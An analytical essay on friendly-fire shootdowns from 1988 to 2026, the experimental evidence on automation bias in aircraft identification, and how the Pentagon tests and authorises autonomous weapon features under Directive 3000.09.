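Most of the cruiser's means of recognising a friendly aircraft were unreliable. Its IFF had failed intermittently during the voyage. Some displays showed old replies, some left out Mode 5 replies, and some did not match replies to the radar picture that the ships shared. The Link 16 datalink, on which friendly aircraft report their own positions, had degraded over several weeks. It was down for about three hours that evening and came back a little over two hours before the shots. The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage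 so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. The radar aircraft overhead also had radar trouble.

The sailors on watch did not know that the IFF was failing. The screen looks the same whether an aircraft's transponder doesn't reply or the ship's interrogator doesn't display the reply, and the crew assumed that their own equipment worked. The investigation, quoted in Air Force Times, blamed "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working.

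Observers aboard the cruiser also wrongly thought that all friendly aircraft had already landed. The Houthis had responded sooner than planners expected, so commanders had reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships. The cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that the change surprised him, and he had called his superiors to voice concern. The Gettysburg's crew had taken no part in planning the strikes, and the plan for defending the air wing had not reached every unit. The cruiser had operated with the rest of the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown.

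Neither account makes clear how long the captain had to decide whether to fire at the first jet. The first jet's crew thought the missile was meant for a drone, and had only seconds to react once it turned towards them. The second jet was about a minute behind, and both launches happened between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Greenwich time, which left very little time to learn from the first mistake before repeating it.

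At 11:25, the strike group's legal officer noticed friendly tracks where the display had shown a cruise missile. Someone on the radio then told the ship to stop shooting, but the officer running the strike group's watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. TWZ adds that people on the cruiser ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. A faster order would probably have come too late for the first jet, and perhaps for the second, but it would have protected the third.

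The investigation found that the captain's decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to him. It also found that the watch team could not help him regain his grasp of the situation, and that action at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the combined risk from poor equipment and limited practice. The Navy removed the captain, Hodges, from command in January 2025. It blacked out the names and punishments in the published report, so outsiders can't see how it divided the blame.

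Navy officials told reporters that other ships had the same problem with their IFF software. This makes the criticism of the cruiser's captain harsher than it first appears, because he could not have repaired the fault and his watch team did not know about it that night. But the equipment had been failing for weeks. A captain who knew its record could have treated every missing reply as doubtful, and asked the carrier's crew which of their aircraft were still in the air before firing at anything near the carrier.

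### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026

Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es on 2 March 2026 during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones, according to CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members ejected safely, and Kuwait acknowledged the incident. The statement does not identify the weapon or the reason for the mistake, which CENTCOM said was under investigation.

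People familiar with the matter told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 of shooting down the three U.S. F-15Es, and that ground fire was no longer the leading theory. Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* cites a Wall Street Journal report that a single F/A-18 may have fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. These reports fit CENTCOM's wording, since a fighter on patrol is part of a country's air defences. But they rely on unnamed sources, and CENTCOM declined to confirm them.

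The third kind of evidence is inference from video. A clip that appeared a few days later shows an F/A-18 and a burning F-15E in the same frame, which suggests a shot from close range. TWZ thought the clip was probably genuine, though unconfirmed, and judged that the weapon was a Sidewinder fired from behind. A former fighter pilot reached a similar conclusion because the survival of all six crew members suggested a missile with a fairly small warhead. The video supports the press reports about who fired, but it doesn't show what the pilot saw on his displays or heard on the radio.

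A Sidewinder sends out no signal, so the F-15E crews may have had no warning until the first missile exploded. The shootdown happened in daylight. CENTCOM gave the time as 11:03 p.m. on the American east coast, which is 7:03 a.m. in Kuwait, and the video shows a clear blue sky. If the press account is right, the pilot who fired was close enough to recognise an F-15E by looking carefully.

It is unknown what the equipment reported. Air & Space Forces Magazine could not establish whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on. The former pilot it quotes said a missing reply would not have justified an attack, because an aircraft must also show hostile intent. Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026), a Romanian report that relays the Wall Street Journal's account at third hand, says Kuwaiti forces declared the F-15s hostile when they appeared on radar. If that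 is correct, the mistake may have begun before the pilot could see the jets, possibly with someone on the ground.

Kuwaiti forces had reasons to expect an attack. An Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port the day before, and Kuwait's defence ministry said its forces had confronted hostile targets around dawn. Crewed Iranian aircraft were also a danger, since a Qatari fighter shot down two Iranian attack jets that week. A former Hornet pilot told TWZ that a ground controller might have directed the Kuwaiti pilot to the wrong aircraft, and that the pilot then saw "what he wanted to see". He thought even this was close to implausible, because he could imagine one accidental shootdown but not two or three.

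That doubt is weaker if the three jets were flying together. If a pilot misidentifies a friendly jet once in 100 encounters, three independent mistakes in a row would happen once in a million times. But a single mistake about a formation of three would happen once in 100 times and could have led to all three shots. Another pilot, whose analysis TWZ mentions, asks whether the attack was deliberate. CENTCOM calls it a mistake, and no published evidence shows otherwise.

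Investigators have published no explanation that settles these points. Valduga (2026) wrote on 24 September, in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, that public information still did not fully explain the misidentification. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists the three jets as lost to friendly fire but gives no cause. It also cites a Pentagon inspector general's report of 14 September, but that report assesses losses from April to June, after the shootdown.

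The US Air Force also lost an F-16 off Oman on 4 December 2026, and its pilot ejected safely. CENTCOM said on 5 December that the cause was under investigation, as quoted in Shafaq News' *CENTCOM* (2026). Unnamed sources said early signs pointed to possible friendly fire, but the Air Force's chief of staff called it "premature to confirm anything", according to Fakti's *Friendly Fire Investigated in F-16 Crash Near Hormuz* (2026).

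### Misled by the machine or by expectation

One explanation for such losses is that the equipment gave people wrong information, and they would have held their fire if it had been correct. If so, the misidentification should start with the equipment. Another explanation is that people saw what they expected and used the equipment to confirm it. In that case, they should already have believed the aircraft was hostile, and should have overlooked or explained away signs that it was friendly.

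| Aircraft lost | Where the wrong identification came from | What the shooters expected | Signs of a friendly aircraft, and who had them | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Hawks, 1994 | The lead pilot's own look | No allied aircraft ahead of them | A one-second IFF reply (lead pilot), earlier radio contact and friendly tracks (AWACS) | About 8 minutes |
| Tornado, 2003 | The Patriot's software | A wide range of possible missile threats | Knowledge of friendly flights (headquarters, without its usual link to the battery) | About 1 minute |
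| Super Hornet, 2024 | The cruiser's crew, working with incomplete data | No friendly aircraft still in the air, and working IFF | Friendly tracks (strike group staff, at the time of the shots) | Not published |
| F-15Es, 2026 | Unknown, possibly a report from the ground | An Iranian attack | The jets' shape, if the pilot was close enough to see it | Not published |

The first explanation fits the Tornado shootdown best. The computer wrongly labelled the aircraft an anti-radiation missile, the missing IFF reply seemed to support that label, and nothing in the board's findings suggests that the Patriot crew expected such a missile before the computer reported one. Their training made them more willing to accept the label, which psychologists would call automation bias. But they had only a minute and no contact with headquarters, so they had little chance to do anything else.

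No equipment labelled the Black Hawks hostile. Their IFF gave no lasting reply, which justified suspicion but no more. The pilots then made the decisive mistake by misidentifying the helicopters visually, though they had enough time for another look. The lead pilot had also received one sign that the helicopters were friendly, a brief Mode 4 reply, but he gave it less weight than the silence that followed. A one-second reply could have been a false signal, so he had some reason to discount it, but he also had reason to call the AWACS and ask about helicopters.

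The lead pilot's request to his wingman shows how expectation can spoil a second check. He named the helicopter type and asked the wingman to confirm it. An open question, such as what type of helicopter he saw, would have forced the wingman to identify it himself or admit that he could not. Instead, the lead pilot took the wingman's reply as a second opinion, though it only reflected his own.

The second explanation also has a weakness: anyone who fires at a friendly aircraft by mistake believes at that moment that it is an enemy, so investigators can always find an expectation afterwards. The explanation is convincing only when there is evidence that the belief came first and that the person had reason to doubt it. There was evidence of both in 1994, but so far there is evidence of neither for Kuwait. The evidence there shows only that the morning was tense, and many other crews that morning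 did not shoot down a friendly aircraft.

Neither explanation alone accounts for the Gettysburg case. The machine gave the crew incomplete data, as the first would predict, and the crew expected no friendly aircraft, as the second would predict. A belief about the machine itself connected the two. Suppose that 2 percent of friendly aircraft appear silent when the ship's IFF works, and that enemies never reply. An enemy is then 50 times as likely as a friend to appear silent. If the ship's IFF is out half the time, 51 percent of friends appear silent, and an enemy is only about twice as likely as a friend to do so. Because the screen looks the same in both situations, a crew that doesn't know about the outages will treat very weak evidence as strong, even if it reasons correctly from what it sees.

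More time would have helped in some of these cases but not all. The Patriot crew probably needed only to wait until the Tornado's path changed. The F-15 pilots had eight times as long but used it to confirm a mistaken identification. In 1994 and 2024, the quickest remedy was to talk to people who already knew that friendly aircraft were there. In 2003, the equipment for doing so had not arrived. These cases can't show how often such conversations or other checks succeed, because the checks failed in all of them.

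The Navy's response to the Gettysburg shootdown addresses both explanations. According to TWZ, it has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in its Aegis ships' combat systems, and its training organisation has started 15 initiatives. Better software will reduce the number of missing replies, and better training may make crews question them. A crew would still need to know whether its own IFF was working at any given moment. A carrier's air defence ship could check this easily, because it usually has friendly aircraft nearby whose positions it already knows. A computer could query them every few seconds and warn the watch team when their replies stopped appearing. The test would have to be that frequent because the Gettysburg's faults came and went.

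## Experiments on trusting a machine's identification

Unlike accident investigators, experimenters can count how often people catch a machine's mistakes as well as how often they miss them. They give participants advice that is sometimes wrong and compare the participants' answers before and after seeing it.

### Two opposite mistakes

Automation bias means relying on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. It can lead to an error of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, as when a crew fires at a track the computer has mislabelled. It can also lead to an error of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, as when a pilot misses a fighter that the display did not mark. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, rejecting a machine's advice when it is right.

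A crew that follows less wrong advice may also reject more right advice. Suppose an aid contradicts a crew's own identification 100 times and is right 80 times. A crew that can't tell good advice from bad and accepts 90 percent of it will follow 18 wrong recommendations and reject 8 right ones, making 26 errors. If training makes the crew more suspicious, so that it accepts only half the advice, it will follow 10 wrong recommendations but reject 40 right ones, making 50 errors. To reduce both mistakes, the crew has to work out which advice is wrong. If a closer look lets it accept 90 percent of the right advice but only 30 percent of the wrong advice, the total falls to 14.

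Following a machine against one's own judgement is often sensible. Suppose an aid is right 99 percent of the time, a pilot is right 90 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. In 1,000 identifications of friend or enemy, the aid alone will be right 99 times and the pilot alone 9 times. A pilot who always defers to the aid will therefore be right in 92 percent of their disagreements, but will also follow all the aid's mistakes. If unfamiliar conditions cut the aid's accuracy to 60 percent while the pilot's stays at 90 percent, deferring will be wrong in 86 percent of disagreements. The pilot needs to notice the change in conditions, which the display may not show.

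### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) tested how people use such advice by surveying about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States.

Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of the wings and tail. They practised five times with no time limit and learned after each answer whether it was right. Each of the ten test rounds then followed the same steps:

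1. The participant had 10 seconds, or 7 in the harder rounds, to identify an aircraft whose features were partly or completely hidden.
2. A recommendation appeared, which the survey attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The survey described this adviser as extensively tested and trained, or as still in testing and training.
3. The participant kept or changed the first answer.

Each round had nine possible versions. In one, participants received no advice and their first answer was final. The other eight randomly varied who gave the advice, how well tested the adviser was said to be, and whether the advice was right.

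Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate varied with how much they knew about AI and how much they had used it. After adjusting for other differences between people, Horowitz and Kahn estimated that the rate was 20 percent among those with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 percent among those with a moderate background, and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. But three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on the background scale, which runs from 0 to 1, so the 16 percent estimate depends on relatively few people.

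People who had done well in practice relied less on the AI. Those who identified every practice aircraft correctly later changed their answers 18 percent of the time after AI advice, compared with over 25 percent for those who identified none correctly. Participants followed a well-tested human analyst more often than a well-tested algorithm, but they followed an algorithm still in testing more often than an analyst still in training.

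A changed answer could be an improvement, because the advice was right about half the time. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in practice, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing, so on average they had little accuracy to lose by taking advice. A more useful measure is how often a change improved the answer. Among people who had done poorly in practice, about half the changes the AI prompted were improvements for those with little background in AI, compared with nearly 70 percent for those with a lot. Background knowledge therefore seems to have helped some people choose which advice to take.

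### Cadets compared with civilians

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Practice answers that were right | 77% | 52% |
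| Changed the answer after advice, according to the paper's text | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Changed the answer after advice, according to its summary tables | 14% | 23% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all the trials analysed | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of trials with wrong advice (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting right AI advice, as a share of all the trials analysed | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |

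*The last three rows cover only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against the picture.*

Kahn and colleagues do not explain why the paper's text and tables give different rates of changed answers. In both sets of figures, cadets changed their answers about 60 percent as often as civilians. Cadets also followed wrong advice less than half as often, which is the study's clearest result. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, attitudes to AI and background in AI, so the cadets' better practice scores do not seem to explain it.

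The figures for rejecting right advice are much less informative. Kahn and colleagues say they selected trials in which the AI contradicted the cadet's first answer, but the totals look too large for that. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine versions of a round involved AI advice, so there were about 524 trials with advice. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted the cadets in only about half of those trials, but Kahn and colleagues analysed 516.

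The totals therefore seem to include trials in which the AI agreed with the participant. If so, when a cadet gave the right answer, heard the AI agree and kept that answer, the paper counts this as rejecting right advice. About 258 of the 516 trials would have involved right advice. If cadets were right as often as they were during practice, that advice would have contradicted them in only about 59 trials, but the table lists 229 rejections. The 44 percent figure therefore doesn't show that cadets distrust algorithms, or that they reject right advice more often than they follow wrong advice.

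The cadets were also more influenced than the civilians by how well tested the adviser was said to be. According to the paper's text, cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6 percent when it was not, while the civilians' rates were nearly the same (11.7 and 11.4 percent). Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Relying on such descriptions makes sense if they are accurate, but in this experiment the adviser described as well tested was wrong just as often as the other. In service, the same habit could lead officers to trust a system whose maker had overstated its accuracy.

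### What the comparison leaves open

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military and AI training may explain the cadets' results, but acknowledge that the study can't prove it. Background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice once they accounted for the other differences, which gives the AI part of that explanation little support. The cadets also all attended an American military academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. The civilians took part in 2022, before the public had much experience of AI chatbots, and the cadets took part in 2025. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited completed the survey, and those who did earned a small course bonus.

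The participants were cadets answering a survey, not fighter pilots or air defence crews in combat. No lives were at risk, and there was no radio traffic or incoming missile to distract them. A crew under attack might follow advice more readily because it has no time to check, or take more care because it knows a mistake could kill someone.

Participants also gave their own answer before they saw the advice. In a cockpit or a missile battery, the machine's label is usually on the display from the start and can influence the first judgement. The experiments would miss that influence, so they may understate automation bias in real operations. They also could not measure errors of omission, because participants who received no advice had no chance to change their answers.

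### Telling people how reliable the aid is

Canadian researchers studied a rifle-mounted aid that works much like IFF. It sends a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies, so a missing reply is as ambiguous as it is with aircraft. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarises three experiments on such aids, including work by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands on whether stating an aid's reliability changes how people use it.

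The researchers counted how often participants correctly engaged enemies and how often they mistakenly engaged friends. From the two rates they calculated sensitivity, the ability to tell friends from enemies, and response bias, the readiness to fire when unsure. An aid should change that readiness by a definite amount. In the standard theory, firing is the better choice when what the soldier sees is at least *t* times as likely to come from an enemy as from a friend:

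*t* = *k* × (share of silent figures who are friends) / (share who are enemies)

As before, *k* is how many times worse it is to shoot a friend than to let an enemy go. If *k* is 1 and half the silent figures are enemies, *t* is 1. If 80 percent are enemies, *t* falls to 0.25, so the soldier needs much less visual evidence to fire. If *k* is 10, *t* is 10 in the first case and 2.5 in the second. A soldier whose threshold doesn't change when the aid improves is ignoring it, and one whose threshold falls below *t* is relying on it too much. The researchers could therefore measure misplaced reliance without asking participants how they felt about the aid.

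Participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability on their own. When the researchers told them how reliable it was, they trusted and relied on it more appropriately. Bryant does not report the size of the effect.

Participants' opinions of the aid were a poor guide to how much they relied on it. Their belief about its reliability was related to their trust in it, and their trust was related to their reliance on it, but belief and reliance were not closely related. In another experiment, changing how the aid worked and presented its answer altered participants' trust but generally not their reliance. Studies that interview pilots about trust, such as those of F-16 pilots who fly with Auto GCAS, therefore also need records of how the pilots respond to the system.

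A stated reliability figure has the same weakness as a classifier's corrected score, since it holds only in conditions like those of the test.

### Targets without a marker

A cue on a helmet visor helps a pilot find the target it marks, but it can take attention away from everything else. Suppose an unmarked fighter stays about 2 miles away, where CSBA puts the chance of spotting it at about 1 in 5 per look. A pilot who has time for six looks and uses them all to search for it has a 74 percent chance of finding it. If checking a marked target takes four of those looks, the chance falls to 36 percent.

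Every target the aid marks may be real in this case, but the pilot makes an error of omission by assuming that part of the sky is empty because the display shows nothing there. The size of the effect depends on how strongly the marker holds the pilot's attention, so testers have to measure it for each display, and they need to include targets that the aid does not mark. In the F-15E cockpit experiment of 1996, every threat in the search came with a warning, so the faster search times can't show whether pilots would have missed a threat without one.

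### Why rare failures are hard to catch

If an aid is wrong on average once in 1,000 uses, about 82 percent of pilots who use it 200 times a year will go the whole year without getting a wrong answer from it, and they will have little idea what a failure looks like. Checking also seems wasteful. If each check takes 5 seconds, a pilot will spend about 83 minutes checking for each mistake found, often when they need the time for something else.

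Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review of experiments, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. People who often see an aid fail have a reason to keep checking it.

A more accurate aid can still be safer overall, even if its users catch a smaller share of its mistakes. Suppose one aid is wrong in 10 percent of cases and its users catch 70 percent of the mistakes, while another is wrong in 1 percent and its users catch only 20 percent. The first leaves 3 uncaught mistakes in 100 uses, and the second leaves 0.8. But designers can't assume that people will catch the same share of mistakes after an aid improves.

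### The Vincennes and the Iranian airliner

The best-known case researchers cite for algorithm aversion is the shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655. The American cruiser USS Vincennes destroyed the airliner over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis air defence system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

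The official inquiry contradicts part of that account. In his endorsement of the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, the most senior US military officer, wrote that Aegis had collected accurate sensor data but was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". People had to make that judgement, so the crew had no machine identification to reject.

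The crew went against correct data on the airliner's altitude. The captain received accurate figures until the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away. A sailor then began reporting that it was descending, although it was climbing and had passed 13,000 feet by the time the ship fired. Three others on watch supported him, but investigators could not tell whether they had concluded this independently. The captain decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first of these reports.

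Besides misreading other information from the ship's equipment, the crew too readily accepted a misleading signal. Soon after the airliner took off, an operator saw a military IFF reply with a code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14 fighters, and announced that the aircraft was an F-14. The airliner was not sending that code. The interrogator accepted replies from a chosen distance and did not follow the airliner automatically. The operator had set it to the area around the airport, which military aircraft also used. Weather conditions that day could carry signals unusually far, so the reply may have come from another aircraft.

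Expectation could account for both mistakes. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and intelligence had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday. The unknown aircraft was heading towards the ship and did not answer repeated radio warnings. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, but no one else questioned the F-14 label. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, found that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major role, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*.

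In an experiment that Bryant summarises, 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided whether the people they met were hostile. When their briefing mentioned a general threat, they reported more enemies but were no better at recognising real ones. They also mistook friends and neutral people for enemies more often, but the difference was marginal.

Crowe argued that neither the IFF mistake nor the altitude mistake was critical. He reasoned that without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain, who had less than five minutes to decide after learning of the potential threat, would probably have acted the same way. This is plausible for the label, since a missing military reply would not have proved the aircraft harmless, but less convincing for the altitude. Crowe himself called a climb or descent potentially a "significant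 indicator", and the false reports came just as the captain was deciding whether to fire. Crowe was also judging his own forces and blamed Iran for most of what happened, so his view of what mattered is weaker evidence than the recorded data.

The case is therefore weak evidence of algorithm aversion, in which a person receives correct advice and chooses not to trust it. Nothing in Crowe's account suggests that the crew distrusted Aegis. They seem to have misread its data while believing that the data supported their judgment.

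### Remedies that researchers have tested

Crowe recommended showing the word "ascending" or "descending" on the ship's large display, so that sailors would not have to work out the direction from changing numbers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the Pentagon planned to modify the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests. Displaying the trend in words addresses the altitude mistake well, because a person under stress can read a word faster than compare two altitudes. But these plans were made after an accident and provide no trial results.

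The Canadian researchers compared ways of displaying the rifle aid's reliability, including a symbol that faded as reliability fell. The fading symbol improved participants' ability to tell friends from enemies. Participants also relied on the aid more appropriately when the display showed the identification and its reliability together instead of separately. A combined display probably helps because a hurried person can't read the identification without also seeing how far to trust it.

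*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested showing people more of the basis for a recommendation, together with feedback meant to bring their trust into line with the aid's performance. The added transparency helped, but the feedback neither made people's use of the aid more accurate nor added to the benefits of transparency. This suggests that people gain more from information about a specific recommendation than from a reminder that they trust the aid too much or too little.

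Explanations can also increase misplaced trust. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which this happened when explanations were simplistic or mentally demanding, especially among people who knew little about AI. In that research, the most effective designs encouraged people to think critically about the advice and verify it independently. In a fighter, that could mean showing the pilot the radar measurements that support a label and leaving enough time to compare them with another source. Reading a longer written explanation would use up that time.

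Simulator training can expose crews to failures they might not see in years of flying. A crew that has watched an identification aid mislabel a friendly aircraft at least knows what to look for. But if every session includes a failure, crews also learn to expect one, and they may check less again after months of correct advice from the aid. Trainers would need to test crews without warning, long after the training, to find out whether they still check.

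## Testing a feature and deciding who may authorise fire

Tests can show how often an automatic feature fails and how often crews notice. Commanders and governments then have to decide what the feature may do on its own, including whether it may attack without a person approving each shot. For American weapons, the main rules on testing and authorisation are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09.

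### Conditions of use and tolerable errors

Testers start by listing the conditions in which crews will use the feature. For software that identifies aircraft, these include distance, viewing angle, weather, the sensors that must be working and the mix of aircraft likely to be nearby. Five conditions with four settings each give 1,024 combinations, and testing each one ten times would take more than 10,000 trials. Testers therefore have to run most of the trials in a simulator and use real flights to check its accuracy. They also need some trials outside the listed conditions to see whether the software returns "unknown" or keeps naming targets with high scores, which does much more harm.

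The evaluator should set the tolerable rates of misses and false alarms before the trials, because afterwards it is easy to accept whatever the feature achieved. The rates also have to reflect how often crews will use the feature. Even if software mistakes only 1 friendly aircraft in 1,000 for an enemy, a force whose fighters check 500 friendly aircraft a day will get a wrong label every two days on average.

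Testers must also decide what counts as a failure. The directive's definition is usefully broad, covering human error, confusing displays, decoys, jamming and unexpected situations as well as broken parts and software mistakes. A manufacturer that excluded every shot a pilot had set up wrongly would be reporting the reliability of the missile alone, rather than of the missile and crew together.

### Faults, decoys and crews

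Normal use rarely produces the failures that matter most, so testers have to cause them. They can feed the software a frozen altitude, a wrong position or a sensor reading that comes and goes, as the air data did before the F-35 crash at Hill. They can't test every combination of faults, since just twenty possible faults give 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. It makes sense to start with faults that share a cause, such as the failure of a shared power supply or ice on several sensors, because these are the most likely to occur together.

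To test whether a feature can be deceived, a separate team should play the enemy, study the feature and choose its own decoys. The AIM-9P looked reliable until someone tested it against Soviet flares. The directive requires weapons to work against "adaptive adversaries", so the team must try something else when a trick stops working.

Trials with crews are harder to design. If an identification aid is wrong once in 1,000 uses, testers would have to watch about 40,000 uses to see 40 mistakes, so they have to insert mistakes deliberately. But a crew that sees several mistakes in an afternoon will start looking for them. One solution is to give each of 40 crews a long, uneventful session with a single unannounced mistake. If 28 crews catch it, the best estimate is that crews catch 70 percent of such mistakes, but the true figure could plausibly be between 55 and 82 percent. The same crews should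 also fly without the aid so that testers can tell whether it helped.

### What a run without failures proves

If a feature fails with probability *p* in each trial, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a small *p*, this chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. At any higher failure rate, a run without failures would happen less than 5 percent of the time. So after *n* independent trials without a failure, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three.

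For the 1,670 automatic recoveries in the Auto GCAS test campaign, 3/*n* is 0.18 percent, or about 1 failure in 560 recoveries. To show that the system fails less than once in 10,000 recoveries, testers would need about 30,000 without a failure. That would take about 1,850 flights at the campaign's rate of 16 recoveries per flight, compared with the 103 flown.

The 0.18 percent limit assumes that the trials were independent, but sixteen recoveries on one flight share an aircraft, a set of sensors, a terrain map and a day's weather. If failures depend mainly on things that change only between flights, the campaign was closer to 103 independent trials, and the limit rises to 2.9 percent. The right figure probably lies between the two.

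The rule also applies only to the conditions the testers sampled. Test pilots chose when to dive and knew a recovery was coming. In combat, a jet may have battle damage or a jammed GPS receiver, and its pilot may be unconscious. Suppose the system fails in 0.05 percent of recoveries under tested conditions and 5 percent under untested ones, which account for 4 percent of real emergencies. The overall failure rate is then about 0.25 percent, above the limit the tests seemed to establish. Four-fifths of the failures come from the untested conditions, and more trials of the usual kind would never reveal them.

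### Moving the threshold

A feature that gives a score needs a threshold above which the crew treats an aircraft as hostile. Suppose testers test an identification program on 100 enemy aircraft and 1,000 friendly ones, and crews would fire at every aircraft it labels hostile. The table uses invented results and counts the less serious mistake as one unit of harm.

| Score needed to call an aircraft hostile | Enemies missed | Friends called hostile | Harm if hitting a friend is 10 times as bad as missing an enemy | Harm if the two are equally bad | Harm if missing an enemy is 10 times as bad |
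|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4 | 60 | 604 | 64 | **100** |
| 80 | 15 | 10 | 115 | **25** | 160 |
| 95 | 40 | 1 | **50** | 41 | 401 |

Each threshold is the best choice under one of the three views of harm. Raising the threshold from 80 to 95 spares nine friends but lets 25 more enemies escape, so it is worth doing only if hitting a friend is more than about 2.8 times as bad as missing an enemy. Testing can't settle that ratio, because it depends on what the aircraft is defending. Commanders should therefore choose the threshold, and engineers should tell them how many friends would be hit and enemies missed at each setting. The directive allows for this trade-off, since it defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission, and adds that this does not mean never attacking.

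The result for the strictest threshold is also uncertain. The trials recorded one mistake in 1,000 friendly aircraft, but the true rate could be nearly five times as high. If testers pick a threshold because it did best in these trials, they need new trials to measure how well it works, since part of its success was luck.

### Retesting after each software change

Test results from one software version may not hold for the next. Strictly, if a change could affect how the aircraft recovers from a dive, the count of failure-free recoveries restarts at zero. Few programmes could repeat every flight, so engineers rerun recorded cases automatically and fly only a sample. Rerunning recorded cases is a good way to catch known errors that have returned, but it is less effective at finding new ones. Developers who keep adjusting software until it passes the same cases may also improve little except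 its score on them. Testers can reduce this risk by keeping some cases secret from the developers.

The directive requires further testing after software changes to confirm that a weapon's critical safety features still work. A new operating mode may need its own tests. The directive also requires evidence that crews can quickly get corrected software when an AI system behaves in unintended ways. These requirements conflict if engineers retrain a model between sorties, as Lockheed Martin did in Project Overwatch, because that leaves little time for anything beyond an automatic check.

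According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, Pentagon guidance that took effect on 8 September 2026 treats AI-written code as unverified and requires a person to approve any AI-written change to a safety-critical function. This approval would help much less with a retrained model than with ordinary code, because retraining changes thousands of numbers, none of which a reviewer can interpret.

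Other new rules favour speed. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memorandum of 28 September 2026 on weapons for shooting down drones, which does not cover combat aircraft. The memorandum bars the services from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. It also tells commanders to weigh the danger of delay as well as the danger of using the weapon. Both ideas are reasonable, since a base without defences is also unsafe, but someone has to judge whether a change is material, and at Eielson a few sensors on the landing gear made an F-35 uncontrollable.

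Testing can also fall behind software, as it did on the F-35 when unstable software halted independent tests in 2024. DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, later reported a shortage of properly equipped test aircraft. The shortage means fewer trials of each version and less chance of finding out why one went wrong. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut DOT&E's funding by two-thirds. The Senate bill Liang describes would make DOT&E responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions.

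### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive's central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on the situation. The rule doesn't require a person to approve every shot. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that the original 2012 directive neither banned autonomous weapons nor mentioned a "human in the loop". Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the 2023 revision did not radically change the policy, and called it an inadequate response to the risks.

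Trained operators must be able to understand the display, see the system's status and switch its functions on and off. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or prompt an operator for further input.

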